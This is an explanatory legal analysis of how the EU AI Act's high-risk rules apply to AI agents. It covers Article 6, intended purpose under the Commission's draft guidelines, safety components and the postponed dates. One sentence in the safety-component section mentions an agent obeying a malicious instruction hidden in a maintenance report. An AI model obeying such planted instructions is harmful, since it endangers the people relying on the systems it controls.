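# When AI Agents Count as High-Risk Systems under the EU AI Act

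## AI agents and the two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a handful of practices and, among lawful systems, places the heaviest duties on those it calls "high-risk". A high-risk system may go on sale only if its maker manages the risks, documents the system, provides for human oversight and shows that the system meets the Act's requirements.

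The Act has no category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the same two routes that apply to every other AI system, one based on product-safety law and the other on a list of sensitive uses. Agents fit these rules awkwardly because the rules depend on what a system is for, and a single agent may both book travel and rank job applicants.

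### What an AI agent is

No article of the Act defines an AI agent, but the European Commission gives a working description on its help desk for the Act, under the heading *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* Under this description, an agent must be able to take in and process input from its environment, and to carry out actions based on that processing that may affect the environment. The Commission's example of an action is a function call, in which the model at the core of the agent produces a structured instruction that other software executes. A chatbot that drafts a reply to an unhappy customer leaves a person to decide what happens next, whereas an agent with access to the firm's mail server and payment system sends the reply and issues the refund.

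The Commission acknowledges that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and that the line between agents and other AI is unclear. "Agentic AI" sometimes means an arrangement of several agents working together, but that usage is also still changing.

The vagueness matters little for classification, because the legal category is the "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines broadly. It covers a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The system may or may not adapt after release, and its objectives may be explicit or implicit. An agent built on a large language model easily meets each element. It is software that works through a series of steps without a person directing each one. Its objective comes from the user's request and the developer's instructions, and it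 infers which tool to use next. Article 3(1) does not name actions among the outputs, but its list (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) is only illustrative, and choosing to issue a refund is a decision in the ordinary sense of the word. The European Commission also treats the existing definitions as sufficient to cover agents, though it describes its thinking as "only preliminary".

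Some products sold as agents will fall outside the Act. For example, a script that moves invoices between folders according to rules a programmer wrote is not an AI system, because it infers nothing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that automated decision-making software is not always an AI system.

The phrase "agentic AI" entered the Act in July 2026, but it does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act to add Annex XIV, which contains codes for "notified bodies", the independent organisations that check certain products before sale. The codes record which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess. Agentic AI appears under the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers.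 A notified body needs this code to assess an agent that is already classified as high-risk.

What an agent does therefore matters more than how its developer built it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study of how the Act and related EU laws apply to agents, concludes that the provider's basic task is to make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Sorting agents by architecture comes second. This is sound advice, because two agents with identical code can end up in different classes if one screens job applicants and the other sorts support tickets. An inventory alone does not determine the class, however, since the provider's intended use also counts.

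### Model and system, provider and deployer

Several firms usually contribute to an AI agent, and the Act treats their contributions differently. An agent is typically built on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. A model is not an AI system on its own, but it becomes part of one when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface (recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble). An agent normally has an interface, instructions and a set of tools, so the agent as a whole is an AI system that contains a model.

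European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Only systems can be classed as "high-risk". Models have their own upper tier, "systemic risk", and the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in placing it there. Neither classification determines the other. An agent that scores loan applicants can be high-risk even if it runs on a small, ordinary model, and a model with systemic risk may power thousands of agents that are not high-risk.

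The Act also separates the provider from the deployer. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. Suppose one company trains a model, a second builds a recruitment agent on it and sells the agent under its own brand, and an employer uses that agent to screen candidates. The first company is the provider of a model, the second is the provider of an AI system, and the employer is a deployer. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the second company. If the employer builds the agent itself, on the same model and for its own recruiters, it is both provider and deployer. Somebody who asks an agent to plan a family holiday is neither. These roles can also change after release,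 for instance when a deployer uses an agent for a new purpose.

### Products and listed uses

Article 6 contains both routes. Under the first, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product (roughly, a part that guards against danger or whose failure creates it). Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an independent body before sale. This route can cover software that sets drug doses inside an infusion pump, but not a voice assistant that tells lift passengers which floor they have reached, even though lifts are in Annex I.

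Annex I lists product laws in two sections. For the laws in Section A, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act's requirements apply directly. For those in Section B, such as the laws on cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the substantive requirements are to be set through the product laws themselves. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026, which matters for agents that control industrial robots.

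Under the second route, set out in Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, even if no product is involved. Annex III groups these uses into eight areas.

| Area in Annex III | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in running road traffic or the water supply |
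| Education and vocational training | Scoring exams |
| Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential private and public services and benefits | Assessing whether a person is creditworthy |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping authorities examine asylum applications |
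| Administration of justice and democratic processes | Helping judges research and interpret the law |

Working in one of these areas does not by itself make an agent high-risk; its use must also be listed. In education, marking pupils' exams is a listed use, but assigning classrooms is not. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines this way and adds that the provider must make the assessment before release and that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that match a listed use but perform only a minor task.

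A system can qualify as high-risk by both routes at once. If the product law is in Section A, the European Parliament and Council settled in the Omnibus that the provider follows the conformity assessment in that law.

Autonomy is not a criterion in either test. An agent that runs for days on a company's servers, rewriting code and spending money, may not fall into any special class, while a simple tool that ranks CVs falls under Annex III. The main dispute about agents and the high-risk rules is whether this is a defect in the law or a sensible focus on the people affected.

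### Regulated but lawful

A high-risk agent may go on sale and into use once its provider and deployer meet their duties under the Act. It must still comply with other law, so an agent that screens job applicants must comply with data protection and equality law whatever its status under the AI Act. Article 5 covers a separate class of practices, which are forbidden however well they are documented. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and "nudification" apps.

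The bans apply to agents in every risk class. For agents, the European Commission draws particular attention to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and says that providers may need to build in safeguards to avoid breaching them. Separate transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content, whatever their risk class. A customer-service agent that is not high-risk can therefore still be subject to the transparency rules, and a high-risk recruitment agent that chats with candidates must meet both these rules and the high-risk requirements.

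Most agents fall under neither route to high-risk status. The European Commission says that most AI systems in general pose limited or no risk, and the structure of Article 6 suggests that this is also true of agents. An agent that writes software, summarises meetings or tracks parcels is not a regulated product, and its purpose is not listed in Annex III. Classification is less certain when a provider markets an agent for everything, because the Commission proposes in its draft guidelines to treat such a system as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently rules them out.

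### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to any AI agent. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council amended Article 113 to postpone the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The postponement also covers the classification rule in Article 6.

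Legislators moved the dates mainly because the supporting material was not ready. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has endorsed for this purpose, its system is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Business pressure also played a part. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), a report from an association of privacy professionals. The new dates are fixed, and Article 113 does not provide for another delay if the standards are late.

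Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant rules began to apply, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The article now refers to Article 113 instead of naming a calendar date, so the natural reading is that the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design hasn't changed.

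According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the decisive date is when the first unit of a "type and model" reached the market, and later units are treated the same way as long as the design is unchanged. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in October 2027 and keeps its design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, even for customers who buy it in 2029. If the provider redesigns the agent in March 2028, all the high-risk duties apply, including conformity assessment.

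Those terms fit physical products such as lifts better than software. A hosted agent has no units, and its provider may alter it every week. Replacing the underlying model, or adding a tool that lets the agent reject candidates without a recruiter, looks like a significant change of design, but correcting a typing error in its instructions does not. Much routine maintenance falls between these cases, and the Omnibus contains no test for whether it counts as a significant change. The grace period is therefore probably less useful to providers of agents than to manufacturers of physical goods, and a provider that relies on it will need records of what changed and when.

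### The standing of the draft guidelines

Much of the detail on how to apply Article 6 comes from the Commission's draft guidelines, which are weaker authority than their tone suggests. Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. After the Commission missed that deadline, a spokesperson said the further delay was to take in as much stakeholder feedback as possible, according to IAPP. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission extended it to 23 July, according to the compliance-software firm Secure Privacy (2026).

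The European Commission states in the draft guidelines that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The same will be true of the final version. The guidelines will still matter in practice because they are written for the national market surveillance authorities, which check whether systems comply, as well as for providers and deployers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects those authorities to follow them. A provider may depart from the guidelines, but it should be ready to defend its reasons to an authority that started from the Commission's interpretation.

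The draft also came out seven weeks before the Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus. It mentions the postponed dates, but its paragraph on existing systems still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, a date the amended Article 111(2) has since replaced. Where the draft and the Regulation differ, the Regulation prevails.

The final guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes the national representatives' meeting on 18 November. It covers work on regulatory sandboxes, AI literacy and prohibited practices but does not mention the guidelines. Advice specifically on agents is at an even earlier stage. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,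 reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, met on 16 November and discussed AI agents as one possible subject for future work.

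## How the intended purpose of a general-purpose agent is decided

Both routes to high-risk status depend on what the provider intends the system to do. An agent built and sold to screen job applicants is easy to classify, but an agent sold for general office work is harder, because it can read CVs as easily as invoices without any change to its code.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls under Annex III if its intended purpose includes any use listed there, whatever its other purposes. An agent with hundreds of harmless uses and one listed use is therefore high-risk, unless it qualifies for the exemption for minor tasks. In its first consultation on high-risk classification, in mid-2025, the Commission had already asked how intended purpose relates to general-purpose systems, according to a note from the law firm Covington, *The European Commission Opens Public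 Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025).

### The documents that show purpose

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, including "the specific context and conditions of use". That use is determined by what the provider has specified in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation. The provider's unstated plans are irrelevant and, on the wording, so is how customers actually use the system.

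For an agent, these categories cover much more than a manual and a brochure. Instructions for use would include set-up guides, libraries of ready-made tasks and pages that explain how to connect the agent to other software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists the software that a recruitment agent typically works with: a calendar, email, an internal staff database and an applicant tracking system, where employers keep job applications. A guide to pulling candidates out of the tracking system and scoring them is much stronger evidence of the agent's intended purpose than a guide to connecting the calendar. The word "statements" also looks broad enough to cover a sales call or a conference talk.

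A harder case arises when a customer asks the agent itself whether it can rank job candidates. No employee of the provider wrote the answer, but it reaches the customer through the provider's product and may persuade them to use the agent for hiring. Neither Article 3(12) nor the general part of the draft guidelines covers such answers. A careful provider would make sure that the agent's answers match the provider's documents.

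Technical documentation is likely to matter less than its inclusion in the definition of intended purpose suggests. The Act requires it only for high-risk systems, so a provider that has decided its agent is not high-risk may never have written it in the prescribed form. In that case, the intended purpose is decided mostly from the instructions and sales material, and the sales material may be written by people who have not read the list of high-risk uses in Annex III.

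In paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission adds contractual arrangements, terms of service and usage policies to the evidence of a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) does not name them, although a term of service can reasonably be read as a "statement". The longer list helps providers as well as authorities, because providers normally set limits on use in contracts and usage policies.

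### Foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that is not in line with the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably foresee. Those systems include other AI systems, so the definition can cover requests from one agent to another. For example, a scheduling agent might receive and carry out another agent's request to sort applicants by suitability before booking their interviews.

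Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so it cannot by itself make a system high-risk. If a system is already high-risk, its provider must account for foreseeable misuse when managing the system's risks. The provider of an office agent that is not high-risk has no such duty under the Act, even if it is easy to predict that recruiters will misuse the agent.

Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk therefore depends largely on where intended use ends and misuse begins. When a recruiter asks the agent to rank 200 applicants, this is an intended use if the provider advertised it and misuse if the provider ruled it out. If the provider never mentioned recruitment, the two definitions give no direct answer, because the ranking does not contradict the stated purpose but the provider did not specify it either.

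### The draft guidelines on systems with many purposes

The Commission addresses this gap in paragraphs 10 to 13 of the draft, which are part of the general principles and apply to both routes.

In paragraph 10, the European Commission sets out the definition of intended purpose and separates intended use from misuse. It also points out that the intended purpose determines a system's risk class and is the basis for judging whether a high-risk system meets its requirements. For example, whether an agent is accurate enough depends on what it is for.

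In paragraph 11, the Commission advises providers to describe the system's envisaged use and functions clearly enough to leave no ambiguity about its scope. If they intend the system for several contexts, they should describe those contexts so that it is possible to check whether any of them makes the system high-risk. Saying that an agent "helps your team get more done" would not be specific enough.

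The most important rule for agents is in paragraph 12. The Commission deems a system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and settings, without consistently restricting how people may use it or ruling out the high-risk uses. Such a system is high-risk from the start.

The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The phrase leaves unclear whether feasibility is a requirement or only describes the clearest cases. Treating it as a requirement makes more sense, since otherwise a text-only agent would count as intended for recognising faces in a crowd simply because its provider had not ruled that out.

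Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot rely on a bare statement that high-risk uses are excluded, for example in the terms of service, if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" in effect provides for those uses or promotes them. All the materials should describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently". The law firm Freshfields likewise concludes that a mere assertion in the terms of service is insufficient. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) goes a little further and warns that broad disclaimers and generic contractual exclusions will not let a provider escape high-risk classification. In the draft itself, the Commission rejects an exclusion clause when the provider's other materials contradict it. It is less clear whether a generic clause that nothing contradicts would also fail,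 but the most likely objection is that it is not concrete.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes paragraph 12 as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed tools. The firm gives Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the legal assistant Harvey as examples of the multi-purpose systems its clients ask about. It expects the presumption to be hard to rebut because many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. To rebut it, a provider has to write limits into its own materials before release. Evidence that customers mostly use the agent for harmless tasks would not be enough.

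Under paragraph 13, the provider makes this assessment itself, subject to supervision by the market surveillance authorities. If in doubt, it can ask those authorities or the Commission's help desk for the Act. The Commission does not describe any step where an authority approves the assessment in advance, so an authority may not examine a borderline agent until it has been on sale for months.

### Whether paragraph 77 fits

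In the draft's part on Annex III, the European Commission explains the phrase "intended to be used", which appears in nearly every entry on the list. According to paragraph 77, the phrase refers to the intended purpose "as defined by the provider". If that purpose does not include a listed use, the system cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). The Commission notes that the entries on remote biometric identification and emergency calls are worded differently, but neither is likely to matter for an office agent.

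Paragraph 12 lets an authority attribute to a provider a purpose that the provider never wrote down, whereas paragraph 77 leaves the definition of the purpose to the provider. The two are consistent if they apply in sequence, and the Commission's cross-reference from paragraph 77 to the general principles supports this reading. An authority first works out the purpose from all the provider's materials, using the rule on broad presentation where it applies, and then compares that purpose with Annex III. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment, a recruiter who ranks applicants with the agent is misusing it, and paragraph 77 keeps the agent out of the high-risk class even if the misuse was predictable. If the provider has marketed the agent for any use, recruitment was already part of its purpose, and paragraph 77 does not keep it out of that class.

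Some tension remains between Article 3(13), where foreseeability describes uses outside the intended purpose, and paragraph 12, where it helps bring uses within that purpose. Including a foreseeable use is easy to defend when a provider advertises "any office task", because that phrase covers ranking job applicants. It is harder when the provider describes email, scheduling and document drafting but never mentions hiring. Article 3(12) refers to what the provider "specified" and to a "specific" context, so a court could well hold that this provider has not specified hiring as a use.

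In support of the Commission's reading, a provider should not gain from being vague, and Recital 85 recognises that general-purpose AI systems may be used as high-risk systems by themselves, without anybody adapting them. But the recital does not settle how much a provider must have said about the system's uses. That reading is therefore strong for agents whose providers invite every use, but weaker for agents whose providers only describe a fairly broad set of tasks.

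### One office agent, three sets of documents

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that can read and send email, open files, fill in web forms and query a company's databases. The code is the same in each version below.

In version (a), the firm promises on its website that the agent will "take on anything your team does at a desk", and no document sets any limit. Under paragraph 12 this agent is probably high-risk, because it can filter job applications, rate employees from their files and judge from bank statements whether a consumer should get a loan, and all of these uses are easy to foresee. The taxonomy in *AI Agents Under EU Law* shows how a small change in use can bring an agent into Annex III. A customer-service agent that handles refunds falls under it when a firm integrates the agent into credit or insurance decisions, and so does an accounting agent that assesses creditworthiness.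 The firm does not need to rule out uses that the office agent has no means of carrying out, such as controlling an infusion pump.

The firm would then have to meet the high-risk requirements for uses it may never have considered. For instance, it would need to show that the agent assesses both borrowers and applicants accurately enough. Most firms would rewrite the documents rather than do that for a general product.

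In version (b), the terms of service forbid "any high-risk use under the AI Act", but a video on the website shows the agent opening forty applications, scoring each one and drafting rejections for the lowest thirty. This agent is almost certainly high-risk, even without relying on the draft guidelines, because Article 3(12) names promotional material as evidence of purpose and the video shows a listed use.

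The outcome could change if the video showed the agent only finding free times for interviews and sending invitations, because the video would then not promote using the agent to rank candidates. DLA Piper lists scheduling interviews among the tasks that may fall outside the high-risk class if they do not affect the substance of a decision. The exclusion clause would still be poor, because an office manager could not learn from it which tasks are forbidden.

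The agent in version (c) is probably not high-risk. The firm lists the excluded tasks in plain language: scoring or shortlisting applicants, rating employees, marking exams, and assessing people for credit or public benefits. The same list appears on the website, in the contract and in the set-up guide. The firm offers no recruitment templates and no connection to applicant tracking systems, and it has built the agent to decline the excluded tasks.

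Paragraph 12 does not require the technical blocks, because it concerns how the provider describes and presents the system. The blocks are still useful evidence that the firm means what it wrote, and they make the excluded uses harder. A determined recruiter could get around them by removing the names from a batch of CVs and asking the agent to rank "supplier profiles". That would be misuse, and a customer who changes the agent's purpose in this way may take on the provider's duties.

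Version (c) works only if the firm excludes every high-risk use. If it excludes recruitment but forgets credit, and still presents the agent as suitable for everything else, the agent is high-risk because of credit. The firm also loses revenue from customers who would pay for an agent that sorts applications.

A firm that does not want to lose those customers might adopt a usage policy that permits recruitment as long as a person reviews each result. Such a policy would confirm that recruitment is one of the agent's intended uses, and the European Commission states in paragraph 70 of the draft that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. A policy that forbids only fully automated hiring decisions has the same weakness, because it still permits assisted hiring. These policies may be sensible protection for applicants, but they do not take the agent out of Annex III. Human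 review can affect the classification only through the separate exemption for minor tasks.

### The dispute over broad agents

Business groups feared that the draft guidelines would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*).

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, makes the fullest version of the argument in its consultation response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It contends that paragraphs 11 and 12, together with a later one on the exemption for minor tasks, "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. BSA wants a system to stay outside the high-risk class if it is presented as general-purpose and clearly not designed for particular high-risk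 uses. Any customer who puts such a system to a high-risk use would then become the provider of a high-risk system. BSA's reason is that the original provider may be unable to see or control what its customers do.

The Act supports part of this argument. Article 25(1)(c) covers a person who changes the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", that was not previously high-risk. The legislators therefore expected some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk class. Paragraph 12 allows this only if their providers set limits, so BSA's word "eliminate" is too strong. The point about control is also stronger for some products than for others. A firm that delivers software for customers to run on their own servers may know little about its use. A firm that hosts an agent runs every step on its own machines and can often block a category of task, even if contracts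 or privacy rules restrict what its staff may read.

In September, BSA sharpened its criticism in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), accusing the Commission of turning a test of intended purpose into a test of capability. BSA says the guidelines require a provider to prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, which no provider of a general-purpose system can technically do. This overstates what the Commission wrote. Paragraph 12 requires limits that are clear and consistent in the provider's materials, but it doesn't require the provider to make misuse impossible. An agent with such limits is therefore not classified as high-risk even if it is highly capable, though a less capable agent without them may be.

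The paper's proposed remedy could leave providers of general agents worse off. BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence about uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", which is the only one in the paragraph that ties the rule to what a system can do. The sentence before it, which deems the purpose of an unlimited system to include high-risk uses, would remain.

The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small developers, relies on paragraph 12 instead of attacking it. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow product with clear and coherent limits does not become high-risk because the model inside it could do more. A two-person company that builds a travel-booking agent on a large language model has good reason to want that in writing. The request is consistent with the draft,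 and the Commission could grant it without changing the rule on broad agents. Both associations also ask for practical guidance on the limits. BSA wants examples of contract terms that suffice, and ACT wants advice on how to document the limits. The general part of the draft contains no worked example of either, which is a real omission given how much depends on how the limits are worded.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety benchmark for agents, argues that when an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, the duties for a high-risk system fall on the agent's provider. It reasons that a high-risk system must have a provider and that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. The conclusion is right for version (a) of the office agent, but the reasoning does not hold for every agent. The Commission's remark about human involvement concerns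 people who supervise a system's output. Users can still depart from the purpose the provider set, which is why Article 25 exists. The paper also suggests that all general-purpose models could become high-risk, but only systems can belong to that class.

Civil-society groups are mainly concerned about unplanned uses. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, pointed out in its response that deployment can turn a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, whatever its original provider had planned. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the organisation asked the Commission to specify when a deployer who changes a system's purpose takes over the provider's responsibilities. Like BSA, it accepts that responsibility can move to the customer. The worry is that an employer whose recruiter types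 one request into a general agent will seldom notice that responsibility has moved.

The concern that providers can avoid high-risk classification through careful drafting is strongest when a provider's documents are faultless but it knows from its own records that a third of its customers are recruitment agencies ranking candidates. Paragraph 12 does not address this case, only that of a provider whose advertising contradicts its contract. Article 3(12) does not list usage records as evidence of purpose, and under paragraph 77 the agent stays outside the high-risk class, even though applicants face the same ranking as under version (b). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that it remains unsettled whether authorities may look past the stated purpose to such use.

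An authority could still look for evidence of purpose in how the provider changes its product and marketing, since providers tend to adapt to what they know their customers do. A provider that responds to recruiters using its agent by adding a CV reader, a price plan for hiring teams or a testimonial from a recruitment agency has created new evidence of purpose. Without such evidence, a finding that the agent is high-risk would rest on actual use alone, and the wording of Article 3(12) gives little support for that. In its final guidelines, the Commission could reduce this uncertainty by stating whether a provider that learns of widespread high-risk use must act on it to keep relying on its exclusions.

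## Agents as safety components of products and infrastructure

A provider's documents matter less when an agent controls something that can injure people. An agent inside a lift or a gas boiler can be high-risk because of what would happen if it failed, even if its provider sells it only as a way to save energy. The Act covers such agents as "safety components", a term used in both Article 6(1), on regulated products, and point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure.

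### The two tests in Article 3(14)

A part of a product or AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The Act did not explain what a safety function was until July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council added that a part has one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. They added this because, according to Recital 7 of the Omnibus, the old wording could make more systems high-risk than the risks justified.

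The safety-function test depends on intended purpose, so the provider's own documents are the main evidence. Examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines include a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person in the robot's work area, and a system that shuts equipment down when gas builds up. A system can also qualify without acting on the machine itself, by detecting abnormal behaviour, spotting worn parts whose failure could hurt somebody, or supervising another safety system. An agent that only watches a safety controller and raises the alarm can therefore be a safety component.

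Under the failure test, the provider's aims matter much less. The European Commission gives the example of a system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but if a fault in the system could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, the system is a safety component. A system that only adjusts heating times to a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill. The key evidence is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail.

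The Commission counts wrong outputs, loss of service, slow responses and gradual drift as failures, whether the cause is an internal error or something external, such as data in an unexpected format. These cover most of what can go wrong with an agent built on a language model, such as misreading a log, calling the wrong tool or waiting too long for the model's reply. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a maintenance report has arguably malfunctioned too, although the Commission does not discuss that case. The danger must be more than theoretical. Serious psychological trauma counts, but purely financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience do not.

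The provider's intention still limits which agents count, because Article 6(1) covers a system "intended to be used as a safety component". The most sensible way to combine this phrase with the failure test is to ask first whether the provider intended the agent to do that job in the product, and then whether its failure would in fact be dangerous. If a building manager connects an office agent to a lift's door controls against the provider's instructions, the original provider does not become a supplier of safety components. But a provider that sells an agent for running lift doors does intend that use, even if it writes that the agent has no safety role.

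### Optimisation, automation and the way back in

The European Parliament and Council also inserted three paragraphs into Article 6. Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. This covers only the aspects of automation that have nothing to do with safety, so an agent is not exempt merely because it automates something. Even then, a system is a safety component under Article 6(1b) if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

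The Commission had already taken much the same position in the draft, so these two paragraphs mainly make that position binding. The word "solely" makes the exclusion hard to use for agents with many tools. An agent that dims a building's lights, answers tenants' questions and decides when to stop a lift after a fault does not qualify, even if controlling the lift is a small part of its work. The exclusion refers to systems "solely used" for these aspects, while Recital 7 refers to systems intended solely for them. The recital's wording is easier to apply because providers classify their systems before anyone has used them.

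Article 6(1b) does not mention property, although Article 3(14) does. Suppose an agent fine-tunes a pressure vessel in a sealed building that nobody enters while the vessel is running. If the agent fails, the vessel and its contents are ruined, but nobody is in danger. On a narrow reading, Article 6(1a) excludes the agent because its purpose is optimisation, and Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion because failure would endanger only property.

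There are two good arguments against that reading. First, the full phrase in Article 3(14) is "health and safety of persons or property", and Article 6(1b) omits persons as well as property, so "health and safety" may be shorthand for the whole phrase. Second, Article 6(1a) excludes only non-safety aspects, and the Act's definition treats protecting property as a matter of safety. Recital 7 also mentions property throughout. The broader reading therefore looks slightly stronger, but a provider could still cite the omission of property, and the final guidelines should address it.

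The draft guidelines also differ from the law in their wording. The Commission says that a system is a safety component where its failure "could endanger" people or property, while the wording is "endangers" in Article 3(14) and "would endanger" in Article 6(1b). The Commission also used "could endanger" on its help desk, in *High-risk AI in regulated products*, shortly before the Omnibus took effect.

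Under Article 6(1b), "would" concerns what follows if the agent fails, not how likely it is to fail, so even a very reliable agent can be a safety component. The difference between "would" and "could" matters when an agent can fail in many ways and only a few are dangerous. For example, most errors by an agent that manages the lights and ventilation in a lift car would merely annoy passengers, but one might switch off the ventilation while people are trapped inside. That one error is enough under a "could" test, whereas under a "would" test the provider can argue that the agent's failures do not normally endanger anyone.

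That argument is weaker than it looks, because the European Commission names "failure modes and effects" as key evidence, which suggests looking at each kind of failure separately. The trapped passengers would be in danger if that particular failure happened. The Commission also defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, so nobody has to be hurt. The word "would" probably excludes only dangers that depend on several further mishaps.

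### When the product needs an outside check

An agent that serves as a safety component of a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale. This condition makes the Act rely on judgements that legislators have already made in product law. According to the European Commission, the Act builds on the classification in the sector's own rules and does not change a product's risk profile.

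EU product laws draw on a common set of assessment procedures, called modules and labelled A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Most of the others involve a notified body, which examines the design, the production or both. A product clearly meets the AI Act's third-party assessment condition if the relevant product law always requires a notified body, and clearly does not if that law lets every manufacturer use module A without restrictions.

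Some laws, including those on toys and machinery, let manufacturers assess certain products themselves under module A, but only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The Commission considers that these products still meet the condition, even if the manufacturer chooses self-assessment, because the legislators considered them risky enough to need either the standards or an outside check. The manufacturer can choose how to prove compliance, but not the risk class. The legislators took the same view in Recital 15 of the Toy Safety Regulation.

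The amended Article 43(3) makes it very difficult to argue that a product is not high-risk because its manufacturer may lawfully assess it itself. The argument is fair on the wording of Article 6(1) alone, since such a product is arguably not "required" to undergo anything. But under Article 43(3), classification as high-risk does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, including the option to rely on harmonised standards. That provision would be pointless if choosing self-assessment took the product out of the high-risk class.

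For products in Section A of Annex I, where self-assessment depends on applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may self-assess only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research, only one AI standard had been published by October 2026, so manufacturers cannot yet meet this condition through standards alone.

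Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the condition for high-risk classification if it needs an outside check solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This affects household agents because smart speakers and thermostats are usually radio equipment. Most smart appliances would be outside the high-risk class anyway, because their failure causes discomfort rather than danger. The European Commission mentions smart door locks and child locks as possible exceptions, depending on their design and on whether children or vulnerable people are likely to use them.

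### An agent that schedules lift maintenance

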